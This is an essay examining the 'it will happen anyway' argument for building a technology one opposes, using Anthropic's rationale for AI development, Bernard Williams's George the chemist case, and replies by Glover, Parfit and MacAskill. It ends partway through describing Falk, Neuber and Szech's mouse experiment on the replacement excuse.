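# The inevitability argument as a justification for developing a technology one opposes

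## What the argument claims and what must be true for it to work

The inevitability argument is that someone who opposes a technology may, or should, help develop it because it will arrive anyway. Weapons scientists and mining companies have used versions of it, and some AI companies now use it to justify building systems that they themselves call dangerous. In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave, Anthropic grants that AI might be one of the most dangerous technologies in human history and calls its own decision to develop it a "calculated bet". Anthropic argues that "if powerful AI is coming regardless", it is better to have safety-focused developers training the most capable models than to leave that work to developers who care less about safety.

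The sentence is short because it leaves most of its premises out. Written in full, the argument needs four:

1. The technology will come anyway, whether or not the speaker helps to build it.
2. The speaker's taking part makes the outcome no worse (the weak form) or makes it better (the strong form).
3. No duty forbids the act of building it.
4. The speaker has no better use for the same effort, such as working to stop the technology.

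Anthropic's version is the strong form. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, its chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), writes that by building carefully, Anthropic could make the overall risk from AI lower than it would be if the company did not exist. This includes what we can call the better-builder claim, that the technology will do less harm if the speaker builds it than if a rival does. The weak form is only the claim that the harm was coming anyway and that one more developer adds nothing to it.

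The premise about duty is a moral claim, so no forecast can establish it. Someone who thinks it wrong to work on nerve gas, whatever the consequences, can accept every prediction about what other chemists will do and still refuse. Philosophers have debated this question mostly through the story of an unemployed chemist called George. Speakers skip the premise about better uses of effort more often than any other. They compare building the technology with doing nothing, which is easy to improve on, but an engineer who turns down the job could instead design safeguards, advise a regulator, organise colleagues or testify to a legislature.

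The argument also requires the speaker to oppose the technology, or at least its arriving so soon. Otherwise the speaker would want to build it even if it weren't inevitable. Amodei's position is mixed in this respect. He calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", and he also gives reasons why it would be undesirable, citing the benefits of AI, the danger that authoritarian states get there first, and his belief that safe AI is possible. This is partly an ordinary case for the technology. The inevitability argument applies only to the speed and risk that Amodei wishes were different.

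What the argument establishes, if it works, depends on which form the speaker uses. A justification shows that an act was right, as when a driver speeds to get a dying passenger to hospital. An excuse lessens the blame for an act that was wrong, as when a driver speeds because the speedometer is broken. The strong form is a justification if all four premises hold. The weak form is harder to classify, because even if the harm would have happened anyway, that gives this particular person no reason to cause it. The positive reason has to come from somewhere else, such as a salary, a contract or interest in the problem. A speaker who sincerely and reasonably believed the strong form but was mistaken, perhaps because no rival was close behind, has an excuse rather than a justification.

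### Inevitable, or only replaceable

"It will happen anyway" conflates two factual claims. The inevitability claim is that the technology will come no matter what any person, or any group that could feasibly form, does. The weaker replaceability claim is that if one particular person or company abstains, another will do the same work.

Suppose five companies can each build the same product, and if any one of them drops out, the product still reaches the market in the same month. The replaceability claim is then true of every company. But if a legislature could realistically pass a law binding all five that would keep the product off the market, the inevitability claim is false.

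The slide from one to the other is easy to make, even for a neutral reporter. Anthropic wrote that powerful AI may be coming "regardless", with no object after the word. Business Today (2026), in *AI could be one of the most dangerous technologies in history*, reported this as a belief that such systems are coming regardless of whether any one company chooses to build them. The magazine's wording is easier to defend than a claim about every feasible group, and it supports a good deal less. It gives a company grounds for doubting unilateral restraint, that is, stopping or slowing without any assurance that rivals will do the same. It gives no grounds for doubting restraint by all of them at once, and if anything it is a reason to go looking for an agreement. (How rivals might reach one is a problem in the game theory of races.)

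The five-company case is also somewhat circular. Each company keeps developing the technology because it correctly expects the other four to do the same, but that expectation is correct partly because all five act on it. What each company describes as a fact about the world therefore depends to some extent on how widely the companies accept the argument.

The phrase also covers several questions: whether the technology will be built, when, how, and by whom. Even if nothing will prevent a technology forever, something may still delay it by ten years. That delay may matter a great deal if people use it to develop safeguards and write laws. It may also do harm if the technology would have cured diseases or removed some other danger in the meantime.

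The strong form works only if the technology's arrival is more or less settled, since otherwise the speaker should be trying to prevent it. It also requires that how the technology arrives, and from whom, be wide open, since otherwise a careful builder could not improve anything. Amodei explicitly accepts this second condition. He rejects the picture of AI as a roll of dice with a fixed chance of disaster and says that the size of the risk depends heavily on the choices of those who build and govern it. The two conditions are consistent, but the usual reason for thinking the arrival settled is competition, and competition strong enough to make every company build may also be strong enough to make every company skip the same precautions. A defender of the strong form therefore has to explain why competition would settle whether the technology arrives but not how.

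### Technological determinism

The inevitability claim draws on an older idea, technological determinism. People mostly use the term to dismiss an opponent, and it covers several claims. One is that technology develops according to its own logic, largely regardless of what anybody wants. Another is that technology shapes society more than society shapes technology. The inevitability argument needs only the first. Someone could accept the second without the first, for example by believing that the car remade the city but that its invention was not inevitable.

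Determinism looks much more plausible at large scales than at small ones. Over centuries, and across many rival states and firms, a useful capability is hard to keep out, because those who refuse it tend to lose ground to those who adopt it. Over five years, inside one laboratory or ministry, what happens depends on budgets, personalities, laws and accidents, and the opposite view, that people's choices shape technologies, fits much better. Much of the confidence behind the inevitability argument comes from the large scale, but nearly all the decisions it is supposed to guide are small-scale ones, such as whether to take a particular job, found a company or train a model.

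The philosopher Nick Bostrom gives the most careful statement of the large-scale view in *The Future of Humanity* (2009), calling it the technological completion conjecture. He proposes that if scientific and technological development efforts do not effectively cease, humanity will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. He reasons that even neglected capabilities come within reach, either because researchers come upon an indirect route to them or because general progress in instruments and understanding makes the direct route so easy that a tiny effort succeeds.

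Bostrom offers this as a conjecture and lists ways it could fail. Some possible capability might be too difficult to reach even with unlimited time. Some technology that people could have developed might never be developed, even though research in general continued. Or research might effectively cease, in which case the conjecture would be true but would imply nothing. He also allows that if history were re-run, the Industrial Revolution might have come at a very different time and place, or not at all.

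The conjecture gives no date, so even someone who fully accepts it gets little help from it with a decision about the next few years. Flying paper lanterns were apparently in use before the year 200, but nobody went up in a balloon working on the same principle until 1783, more than fifteen centuries later. The conjecture is also only about capabilities, not about particular products or who makes them. As Bostrom notes, obtaining a capability does not imply that anyone will use it in a given way, or at all.

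In *Is AI dominance inevitable?*, the philosopher Nir Eisikovits objects that the determinist case for AI is exaggerated and oversimplified. His best example is the smartphone. For about fifteen years people treated smartphones and social media as a fact of life, but after evidence of harm to teenagers' mental health emerged, school districts across the United States began to ban phones. This is good evidence that people can limit a technology's use, but poor evidence that they can stop its development, since companies went on making the phones that schools restricted. Limiting use may be all an opponent needs if the harm comes from widespread use, but the phone bans offer little reassurance if the danger lies in anyone having the technology at all.

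Eisikovits is more cautious about weapons. He grants that the argument "has real purchase" there, because if China and Russia are developing autonomous weapons, the United States has a reason not to fall behind. But he objects that surrendering completely to this reasoning distracts from the possibility of agreeing on limits with those adversaries.

Bostrom later pointed out that people use the claim selectively. When a policymaker proposes to cut funding for a risky field of research, scientists and their advocates often reply that the cut is futile because researchers elsewhere will do the work anyway. Almost nobody makes the same argument against an increase, though if the work will get done regardless, the extra money is wasted and the scientists should ask the government to spend it on something else.

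He offers two explanations. The first is self-serving bias, since researchers like arguments that end in more research. The second is more charitable. Suppose a technology brings a small benefit to its inventors and their country, and a larger harm to everybody. If the harm will come no matter who invents it, even a fairly altruistic country may decide that it might as well collect the benefit. This is the weak form of the inevitability argument, applied to a country. It explains the double standard without accusing anyone of hypocrisy, but it makes the benefit to the inventors the reason for taking part, and a speaker who reasons this way should say so. The futility reply also fails, even if every feasible technology arrives in the end, because funding can still change when it arrives, who builds it and what else exists by then.

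### A test of outcomes

The second premise, that taking part does not make things worse, can be put as an inequality. Let p be the chance that the technology arrives without the speaker, and q the chance that it arrives with the speaker's help. Let Ho be the harm if others build it and Hm the harm if the speaker does. Let C be the cost of earlier arrival, since another capable builder usually brings the date forward. Taking part leads to less expected harm than abstaining only if

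q × Hm + C < p × Ho.

In an invented example, the technology is 90% likely to arrive without the speaker and 95% likely with the speaker's help (p = 0.90, q = 0.95). Others would do 100 units of harm by building it (Ho), and the speaker would do 90 (Hm). The speaker's help also makes the technology arrive earlier, which adds 5 units of harm. The expected harm is then 0.95 × 90 + 5 = 90.5 if the speaker takes part and 0.90 × 100 = 90 if the speaker abstains, so taking part does slightly more harm even though the speaker is the safer builder. If earlier arrival adds no harm, taking part does less harm than abstaining, 85.5 against 90. The table adds two cases with the same Ho and Hm.

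| Invented case | Taking part: q × Hm + C | Abstaining: p × Ho |
|---|---|---|
| p = 0.90, q = 0.95, C = 5 | 90.5 | 90 |
| p = 0.90, q = 0.95, C = 0 | 85.5 | 90 |
| p = 1, q = 1, C = 5 | 95 | 100 |
| p = 0.50, q = 0.60, C = 0 | 54 | 50 |

When p and q both equal 1, the technology is inevitable, and the test is only whether the speaker's margin of safety exceeds the harm added by hurrying. When arrival is an even chance, the same builder fails the test even though hurrying adds no harm, because joining raises the chance of arrival by a fifth and reducing the harm by a tenth does not offset that. The inevitability claim matters to the argument because it limits the harm joining can do by making arrival more likely. If arrival is already 90% likely, the speaker can add at most ten percentage points.

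Comparing the builder with someone who abstains and does nothing else makes building look too good, because it ignores the premise about better uses of effort. Suppose the speaker would otherwise have joined a campaign that lowers p from 0.90 to 0.85. The harm is then 85 if the speaker doesn't build and 85.5 if they do, so taking part is the worse choice even if earlier arrival adds no harm.

Hm has to mean the total harm in a world where the speaker is among the builders, not just the harm from the speaker's own product, because adding a more careful company to an industry does not remove the careless ones. If a company's own systems never hurt anyone but its rivals behave exactly as they would have without it, the company has hardly lowered the total. Amodei's case therefore depends heavily on influence. He argues that safety practices spread from Anthropic to its competitors through published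 research and through recruits who tell other companies why they turned them down. He calls this process a "Race to the Top".

The influence is stronger for a company in the lead, he acknowledges, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". In the terms of the test, being ahead lowers Hm but also raises C. This looks like a problem for the strong form in general, not just for Anthropic, because a builder big enough to change how the others behave is probably also big enough to speed them up.

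Nobody can measure these quantities directly. We can observe only one course of history, so either p or q will always be a guess, and in the first two rows of the table, changing one term by five units reverses the answer. The test is better for finding terms that an argument leaves out than for reaching a verdict. For example, a company that talks at length about being safer than its rivals but never mentions acceleration has implicitly set C to zero.

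### Whether the speaker means it

People who dislike the argument often reply by pointing to the speaker's financial interest. Eisikovits observes that companies and entrepreneurs working on AI have an obvious interest in the public seeing AI as inevitable, because they make their living from its adoption. That is true, but it doesn't show whether AI is inevitable. An argument is sound if its premises are true and its conclusion follows from them. It is sincere if the speaker believes it and acts because of it. A speaker can therefore give a sound argument insincerely or sincerely rely on an unsound one.

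Outsiders usually cannot estimate Hm or q, because the relevant facts are inside the company. They have to rely on the speaker's figures, so it matters how much the speaker's interests bias those figures. A self-interested motive does not refute the argument, but it is a reason to seek estimates from someone else.

A developer may say publicly that it would rather see a technology not built, or built more slowly. This professed reluctance is harder to judge when commercial success is part of the developer's plan. Anthropic, for example, says that commercial success is central to its mission because it pays for research on frontier models and gives the company more influence over policy and industry norms. A reluctant developer with this plan will do many of the same things as a merely ambitious one, such as raising money, selling subscriptions and training a bigger model. An observer can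 learn much only from the occasions when the two would act differently, and five questions help to identify them.

A speaker's reluctance is more credible if they have given something up because of it, since stating misgivings requires no sacrifice and may even be good publicity. Amodei claims that Anthropic has at many points given up revenue, or large parts of its commercial lead, to make a choice in line with its mission. If so, that is the right kind of evidence, though it comes from the company itself. An outsider would want to know how much Anthropic gave up, when, and whether a regulator or an important customer would soon have forced the same choice anyway.

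A worry that someone put on record before having a financial stake cannot have been invented to protect that stake. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) says the founders were not confident that the arrival of AI would go well, but the company was already in business when it published this. Amodei points to work on AI's risks in 2016, long before Anthropic existed. This is some evidence that his reluctance to build AI is sincere, but it is weaker than it might be, because someone can worry about a technology's risks without being reluctant to build it, and he also says he entered the field in 2014 because of what AI could do for medicine.

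Someone who builds a technology only because the alternatives are worse should be able to say what would make them stop. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that building AI safely was impossible. That is more than many developers offer, but the condition depends on what the company believes, so nobody outside could tell when it had been met. A commitment to stop if a test run by someone else gave a result specified in advance would bind a developer much more tightly.

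Does the speaker work to make the inevitability claim false? This may be the most revealing of the five questions, since a person who truly regrets that others would carry on has good reason to want them stopped or slowed too. In another essay, Amodei conceded that the measures safety advocates, including Anthropic, had mostly pressed for, such as transparency laws and export controls on chips, were "not enough", though they "have felt like all that was possible". By November 2026 he was proposing legislation that included speed limits on AI systems that improve themselves, and pacing, which means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities without halting it. Such a record is hard to interpret because what is politically possible depends partly on what the richest companies in the industry ask for, so a developer that waits for a proposal to become realistic before backing it affects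 how long that takes.

The last question is whether the speaker considered alternatives to building. Evidence that they did so before deciding would include memos, arguments with colleagues, or a stated reason why safety research outside a frontier company, government work or open opposition would achieve less. Anthropic gives such a reason when it claims that commercial success funds research and brings influence. But any profitable company could say the same, so the claim needs a comparison with what people with the same skills and fears achieved without building.

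## George the chemist and the philosophers' dispute over being replaceable

The story of George the chemist comes from Bernard Williams's half of *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973), in which he and J.J.C. Smart took opposite sides. George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and is struggling to find work, and his poor health limits the jobs he can do. His wife has to work to support the family, and their small children are suffering as a result. An older chemist offers to get George a decently paid job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological warfare. George says he can't accept, because he opposes such warfare.

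The older man replies that he isn't too keen on the research himself, but that George's refusal won't make the job or the laboratory go away. He knows that if George refuses, the job will go to another young chemist who has no such scruples and will probably pursue the research with greater zeal. He confides that he is offering to help partly because this other man alarms him. George's wife sees nothing particularly wrong with the research.

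The older chemist claims that George is replaceable in this one job, not that chemical weapons are inevitable. He also argues, in an odd version of the better-builder claim, that George would do less harm because he would be less enthusiastic about the work.

Williams pairs this case with another. Jim, on a botanical expedition, wanders into a South American town where soldiers are about to shoot twenty Indians, picked at random, to discourage protest. The captain offers Jim, as an honoured guest, the privilege of shooting one of them. If Jim accepts, the other nineteen go free, but if he refuses, a soldier called Pedro will shoot all twenty. The captives are begging him to accept.

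### What Williams concludes

A utilitarian, who judges an act by the total well-being it produces, would tell George to take the job and Jim to shoot. Part of Williams's complaint is that a utilitarian would also find both answers obvious. Many people would wonder whether George could possibly be right to take the job, and even someone who came to think that Jim should shoot might doubt that it was obvious.

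Williams traces the utilitarian answers to a doctrine he calls negative responsibility. If only outcomes matter, George is as responsible for what he fails to prevent as for what he does, even if the harm would come about through another chemist's free decision. Williams objects that this leaves out the other person. Pedro has his own intentions, and Jim's refusal would give him an opportunity to act on them without making him fire. If the captain had told Jim that his refusal left no alternative, Williams writes, "he would have been lying, like most who use that phrase".

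Williams's objection from integrity is that people don't only want things like food and comfort. They also have what he calls commitments, which may be to a person, a career or a cause, and one cause he mentions is the abolition of chemical and biological warfare. A utilitarian has to treat George's opposition to these weapons as one source of satisfaction among many, which George should give up whenever doing so would produce more satisfaction in total. In this case it would, largely because of what the zealous chemist wants. Williams thinks it absurd to demand that someone set aside a conviction he has built his life around just because other people's projects have changed the total. George's actions would no longer flow from his own convictions, which is what Williams means by an attack on his integrity.

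Williams argues that a utilitarian can't consistently give much weight to the guilt George would feel, and his own objection doesn't depend on it. If taking the job is best before anyone counts George's feelings, then by utilitarian standards the guilt is irrational, and there is a strong case for ignoring it. To George, the guilt matters because it expresses his belief that the job is wrong, and a utilitarian who counts it only as an unpleasant experience hasn't addressed that belief.

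Williams thinks the utilitarian answer is wrong for George and probably right for Jim. He doesn't say that consequences are irrelevant or that integrity always outweighs them, and he warns that these considerations don't solve practical dilemmas by themselves. He also doesn't rely on the general distinction between acting and letting things happen, which he considers important but too unclear to settle hard cases. He doesn't fully explain why Jim's case differs from George's, but he suggests it may matter that the people at risk are in front of Jim, rather than hypothetical, in the future or somewhere else.

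Williams also concedes that invented examples arbitrarily restrict the alternatives, and that this complaint might apply particularly to George's case. A real George could keep looking for other work, or take the job for a year while he looked.

The best reply to Williams depends on what George is committed to. If he is committed to never making these weapons himself, taking the job violates his commitment. But if he is committed to there being fewer of them, and the older chemist is right about the other candidate, taking the job would serve it. Williams's own example of a cause, the abolition of chemical and biological warfare, sounds more like a commitment about the world than one about George's conduct. A defender of Williams could answer that people's convictions are rarely so tidy, and that someone who really abhorred these weapons wouldn't see making them slowly as just another way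 to oppose them. That seems right as psychology, but it doesn't address the zealous candidate, who violates no conviction of his own by taking the job. If it is wrong for him to take it, the reason can't be his integrity.

### Glover on making no difference

In *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*, Jonathan Glover (1975) defends the consequentialist view that only an act's consequences make it right or wrong, but he thinks the excuse "someone else will do it" fails more often than people who use it think. His first examples are a scientist who goes to work on chemical weapons and British arms sales to South Africa. He observes that if the excuse works in these cases, it is hard to find a wrong it wouldn't cover, since somebody will always be willing to work as a hired killer, run a gas chamber at Belsen or torture prisoners for the South African police.

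Glover distinguishes two arguments that people confuse. The first is that an act makes only a tiny difference, as when someone gives nothing to famine relief because the famine will go on regardless. The second is that it makes no difference at all, either because someone else would do the same thing or because one person can't change the result, as with a single vote in a large election.

The claim about tiny differences often comes from an illusion of scale. Saving one life matters just as much when millions of other people remain in danger. The claim can also come from a mistake about thresholds. An election has an absolute threshold, so a vote that doesn't tip the result has no effect on who wins. A power shortage has no such threshold. Using an electric heater may lengthen everyone's blackout by a hundredth of a second, which nobody would notice, but if enough people do it, the blackout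 becomes noticeably longer.

Glover imagines a village where a hundred unarmed people are eating lunch. A hundred armed bandits arrive, and each takes one villager's meal. Before their next raid, the bandits begin to have moral qualms. Each bowl holds a hundred beans, and nobody can perceive the loss of pleasure from a single bean, so this time each bandit takes one bean from every bowl. The villagers go just as hungry, but each bandit can now claim that he has done nobody any noticeable harm. Glover concludes that we should divide such harm among the acts that cause it rather than treat each act as harmless. If a hundred acts together cause a noticeable harm, each accounts for a hundredth of it. He calls this the principle of divisibility.

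The principle doesn't apply to George. If one bandit had stayed at home, the villagers would have kept a hundred beans between them. But if George turns down the job, the zealous chemist takes it and the victims gain nothing. The bandits' case would be like George's if another bandit were ready to replace anyone who stayed at home.

Asking "what if everyone did that?" doesn't help either. Glover draws on the philosopher David Lyons, who argued that this test gives the same result as looking at one person's act, once the description of the act includes everything relevant. We would have to ask what would happen if every qualified chemist took such a job whenever an equally qualified chemist would otherwise take it, and the same research would go on. Versions of the test that ignore how other people behave do give different results, but some are disastrous. A country in a balance of terror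 that ignored its rivals' likely reactions might conclude that it should disarm, and it might be destroyed if it disarmed alone.

Someone might object that it is unfair to leave the work, or the sacrifice, to others. Glover accepts this objection when people are pushing a car uphill, because one person's idleness makes the others push harder. He rejects it for voting, because staying at home doesn't make voting harder for anyone else. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), a set of course notes, points out that a believer in fairness could call leaving the work to others unfair even if it burdens nobody. This could apply to George if other chemists were refusing weapons work on principle, since he would owe his job partly to their sacrifice.

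Glover's own criticism of the excuse is that taking the job may have worse total consequences than refusing it, even if someone else would otherwise do the research. A scientist who refuses can look for more useful work, whereas the person who would otherwise get the weapons job may not care whether his alternative is useful. Refusing on principle may also influence colleagues, while a rival who fails to get the job will only complain about the shortage of posts. Someone who refuses can also campaign against weapons research without looking like a hypocrite.

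Glover disagrees here with Williams, who dismissed effects of this kind in George's case because George is not in a public enough position and other chemists have probably made up their minds already. Glover accepts that most individuals attract little attention, but he thinks that "acts of moral independence help to create a climate where social pressures are less".

One refusal can also encourage others, an effect Glover calls a spiral. A small party that gains votes looks more likely to win, and so gains more votes. Similarly, each chemist who turns down weapons work may make it slightly easier for the next one to do so, until the laboratories struggle to fill their posts. Refusals that each looked pointless at the time would then have made the replaceability claim false. Glover warns that we usually can't tell where a spiral will begin or how fast it will grow, so the possibility of one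 doesn't settle what George should do.

Side effects don't always count against taking the job. Glover imagines a scientist with little standing among his colleagues, a large family to support and almost no chance of other work, which is close to George's situation, and says he should not necessarily refuse. If the side effects aren't bad enough, Glover thinks we should accept the no-difference argument. He rejects what he calls the Solzhenitsyn principle, after the novelist's remark in his Nobel lecture that the lie may come into the world, but not through him. Glover finds something self-regarding in this when other people will suffer for it. He jokes that Jim might explain that he has read an interesting article by Bernard Williams and must therefore preserve his integrity and let nineteen people die, although Williams himself thought that Jim should probably shoot.

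Glover's conclusion is hard to accept in his own opening examples. If a man could run a gas chamber without any bad side effects, and someone just as efficient would otherwise run it, Glover has no grounds for calling the man's act wrong. He suggests that we resist such results partly because we confuse judgements about acts with judgements about people. We rightly admire people who have a horror of killing, because that trait does a great deal of good, but we wrongly infer that they are right whenever they act on it. This may explain some of our reluctance about Jim. It is a less convincing explanation for the gas chamber, where most people object to the act and not just to the character of anyone who could do it.

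### Parfit on acts that harm together

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit proposes a way to condemn some acts that make no difference while still caring about outcomes. Suppose two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either bullet alone would have killed him. Neither has made his fate worse than it would otherwise have been, so if we assess their acts one at a time, it seems that nobody has harmed him. Parfit thinks this is absurd. He argues that an act that harms nobody by itself can still be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm someone.

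If this applies to George, who would join a staff whose joint work produces weapons, the other members of the harmful group must be his colleagues and the people who run the laboratory. The zealous chemist is not a member, because he will do no research at this laboratory if George takes the job, whereas both gunmen fired.

Parfit also limits the group who together harm someone to the smallest group of whom it is true that, if they had all acted differently, the harm would not have happened. In his example, a poisoner tricks someone into drinking a poison that will soon kill them painfully. A bystander can save another person's life, but only by doing something that, as a side effect, kills the poisoned person immediately and painlessly. Parfit thinks the bystander should do it. The poisoned person loses nothing, and only the poisoner has harmed them.

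If the older chemist is right, George resembles this bystander more than the gunmen, because the harm is coming anyway and his part in it makes it smaller. If the people who fund and direct the laboratory had closed it, it would have produced no weapons and George would have had no job to take, so they seem to be the smallest group. Unfortunately, the same reasoning may also excuse the zealous chemist, as long as someone else is ready to replace him.

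Parfit's principle therefore works best when several people all do the harmful thing and each does enough to cause the harm alone. If five firms sell the same poison to the same customers, none can excuse itself by pointing out that the other four would have met the demand, because all five together make the difference. A strict consequentialist may still ask what one firm would achieve by withdrawing, which may be nothing. Under the principle, the firms should all stop together, but this does not settle what one firm should do while the others continue.

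### MacAskill on careers

William MacAskill (2014), in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, uses replaceability as a general way to compare jobs. Suppose Sophie would save ten lives a week as a charity worker, and the person who would otherwise have the job would save nine. By taking the job, she saves one additional life a week, not ten. MacAskill argues that someone like Sophie could often do more good by taking a better-paid job and giving much of the money away, even in what he calls a morally controversial career, such as one in the oil or arms industry. He excludes careers he calls reprehensible, such as hit man or concentration camp guard.

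In one of MacAskill's cases, Sophie becomes an engineer at a petrochemical company. Someone else would otherwise have had the job, and since she cares about emissions, she will probably cause no more of them than that person would have, and perhaps fewer. Nobody is then worse off because she took the job, and the people who benefit from her donations are better off. MacAskill argues that the world's poorest people, if well informed, would all want her to take it.

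A trader who speculates on wheat is harder to defend, because she will make different trades from her replacement and so harm different people. If she does less harm than her replacement would, MacAskill compares her to someone who diverts a runaway train from five people towards one. If she does as much harm or more, he thinks only a significantly greater benefit from her donations could make the job preferable. He also relies on the harm being an unintended side effect. This condition fits weapons research badly, because the laboratory's purpose is to make weapons that work, even if George privately hopes they won't.

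MacAskill grants for the sake of argument that Williams is right about George, but replies that many careers are not like George's. Many young people have no deep commitment against the industry they might join. Others have one that rests on a mistake, because they haven't noticed that working in the industry could serve what they care about. Friedrich Engels worked for a capitalist firm, in a job he hated, to fund Karl Marx's research, and MacAskill thinks Engels showed more integrity by doing so than he would have by refusing.

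MacAskill's other historical example, Oskar Schindler, is closer to George's case. Schindler ran munitions factories for the Nazis, deliberately made them less efficient than another manager would have, and used the money to save 1,200 Jews. But Schindler was in charge, whereas George would be a junior employee who might be dismissed for working slowly. Glover discusses a scientist who plans to work just hard enough to keep his job, and warns that constant deception at work is hard to keep out of the rest of one's life. MacAskill admits that people in careers they dislike may burn out or adopt their colleagues' values. He suggests that they protect themselves by announcing their intentions publicly, which George could hardly do if he had joined the laboratory to slow it down.

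Comparing George with a single replacement is also too simple, as Benjamin Todd (2012) had argued in *Which ethical careers make a difference?*. The person who doesn't get the job goes somewhere else and may displace another person, who may displace someone else in turn. Suppose George would advance weapons research by 60 units a year and the zealous chemist by 100, so hiring George seems to prevent 40. If the zealous chemist then gets a job at another weapons laboratory, ahead of someone who would have contributed 70, the two posts produce 160 units. They would have produced 170 if George had refused, so George has prevented only 10. If the other laboratory would otherwise have hired someone as slow as George, he has prevented nothing.

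80,000 Hours, MacAskill and Todd's careers organisation, later played the argument down in *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015). The article suggests asking a potential employer what it would do if it couldn't hire you, and notes that someone who fits a job well is probably not especially replaceable. It also says that concluding from replaceability that a job has little impact requires a much more detailed analysis. The older chemist knows who would get the job if George refused and how that person would behave, but real applicants can rarely be so sure.

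A blog post from the Oxford Uehiro Centre raises a psychological worry about earning money in harmful industries to give it away. Donors can feel wholly responsible for the good they do but only partly responsible for the harm, because they share that responsibility with everyone else in the industry. They may therefore overestimate the net good they do, even if the method of comparing outcomes is correct.

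### Common practice and complicity

In business, people who defend harmful work more often argue that competitors already do it than that a rival would do it if they didn't. In 1991, Ronald Green of Dartmouth College proposed five conditions under which "everyone's doing it" can morally justify behaviour that is common but undesirable, and tested them on business cases. Meeting these prima facie conditions creates a presumption in favour of the act, which a weightier moral consideration can still defeat. Richard De George (1991), in *Green and Everybody's Doing It*, replied that people don't usually accept the claim as a moral justification for an otherwise immoral act, and noted that children try it on their parents without success. Green (1991) answered him in *Everyone's Doing It*.

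The best case for sometimes accepting the claim goes back to Thomas Hobbes. If others are breaking a rule, it may be permissible for me to break it too, to avoid an unfair disadvantage. This is most plausible for rules that protect competitors from each other, because a firm that breaks such a rule can hardly complain when its rivals do the same. It is much less plausible when the victims are outsiders. The people a chemical weapon would kill have broken no rule and gained no unfair advantage over George, so he owes them no less because other chemists make such weapons.

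If that claim still holds, George may be complicit in a wrong even though he isn't the main wrongdoer. Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin, in *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), treat complicity as a matter of degree. People who contribute to someone else's wrong are more to blame if the wrong is worse, if their contribution matters more to it, and if they contribute more freely and knowingly. They are even more to blame if they share the wrongdoer's purpose. Complicity counts against an act but doesn't always rule it out, so an aid agency that feeds refugees in a camp run by killers may be complicit in what the killers do and still be right to stay.

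George would know what he was contributing to, but he would be less to blame than the zealous chemist because he wouldn't share the laboratory's purpose and his family's needs limit his freedom to refuse. It is harder to say how much his contribution matters. If we only compare it with what would have happened without him, a replaceable chemist contributes nothing, and if all his colleagues are replaceable too, nobody on the staff has contributed to the weapon. An account of complicity has to look instead at what each person's work does in the project.

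A consequentialist can reply that George already knows how much harm each choice would lead to, and that grading his complicity doesn't help him choose. Lepora and Goodin would say that complicity itself counts against taking the job. But they offer no common unit for weighing complicity against a reduction in harm, which is the comparison George has to make. Their account is more useful for deciding how much to blame him afterwards.

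### What a true replaceability claim can justify

If the older chemist is right about everything, a strict consequentialist should accept the replaceability claim as part of a justification, and should tell George to take the job if the total consequences, including side effects, are better than those of refusing. If the consequences are equal, George may take the job or refuse it. If they are otherwise equal but the job benefits his family, he should take it.

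Someone who thinks the duty not to harm people exists for the sake of the potential victims can reach the same answer if George's taking the job leaves none of them worse off. That condition is hard to meet, because George would make different discoveries from the zealous chemist, and different weapons might kill different people, some of whom would otherwise have lived. The case would then be more like the wheat trader's than the petrochemical engineer's, and a smaller total harm might not justify taking the job, particularly as the research is meant to produce weapons.

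Williams thinks the claim is relevant but can't settle the matter, because George also has to ask whether he can do this work without abandoning what he stands for. Someone who believes in an absolute prohibition on weapons research would give the claim no weight in deciding whether the job is permissible. Glover objects that the list of such prohibitions would have to be very long and would rest only on intuition or authority. But anyone who thinks it wrong to run the gas chamber even without side effects already accepts at least one such prohibition.

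Even if it is wrong for George to take the job, what he believes about his replacement can still lessen the blame. He would have acted in the hope of slowing the research, and under severe pressure from poverty and poor health. These facts excuse him more than the fact that somebody else would have done the work. The zealous chemist may be just as easy to replace, and that gives us no reason to think better of him.

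## Experiments on the excuse that someone else will do it

When people defend a self-interested act by saying "if I don't do it, someone else will", economists call this the replacement excuse. It is common in public life. In October 2016, members of the British parliament wanted to suspend arms sales to Saudi Arabia because of alleged war crimes in Yemen. Boris Johnson, then Foreign Secretary, replied that other Western countries would quickly supply the arms instead, "with nothing like the same compunctions". Like George's older chemist, he combined a replaceability claim with a better-builder claim. Andrew Fastow, the finance chief who helped to hide Enron's losses, said that the company would just have found someone else if he had refused, "but that doesn't excuse it". *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes* (Armin Falk, Thomas Neuber and Nora Szech, 2019) quotes both men as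 examples of the reasoning it tests.

Experiments can show whether people behave worse when someone else could take their place, and what they believe about those others, but not whether the excuse is a good argument.

### A mouse or ten euros

Much of this research goes back to *Morals and Markets* (2013) by Falk and Szech. As the science-humour site Improbable Research reported in *Experimentally kill a mouse in/for/because of the market* (2013), participants chose between saving a mouse's life and receiving money, alone or by trading in a market. When people decided alone, 45.9% were willing to have a mouse killed for €10, compared with 75.9% in a market where each person could make at most one trade.

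Other economists dispute this apparently strong evidence that markets weaken people's scruples. Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir repeated the experiment and got the same main result, but after running further versions they concluded that repetition caused it. Falk and Szech had compared a single decision made alone with a series of decisions made in a market. The difference disappeared when people in both settings decided repeatedly.

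The experiment is also a poor test of the replacement excuse, because in these markets at least one person in every trading pair could reduce the number of trades by refusing. Economists call such a person pivotal, meaning that their choice decides the outcome. To test the excuse, an experimenter has to change how likely people are to be pivotal and keep everything else as similar as possible.

Falk, Neuber and Szech tested this excuse in an experiment with 252 people, mostly undergraduates, in a concert hall in Bonn. Participants first watched a video of mice being gassed. Each then chose either to take €10 and have the experimenters gas a healthy young mouse, or to take nothing and let the mouse live.

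Of these people, 124 decided alone, each about one mouse. The other 128 decided in groups of eight, without seeing each other's choices. Each group had eight mice, and all eight would die if even one member took €10. A member who took the money received it whatever the others did.

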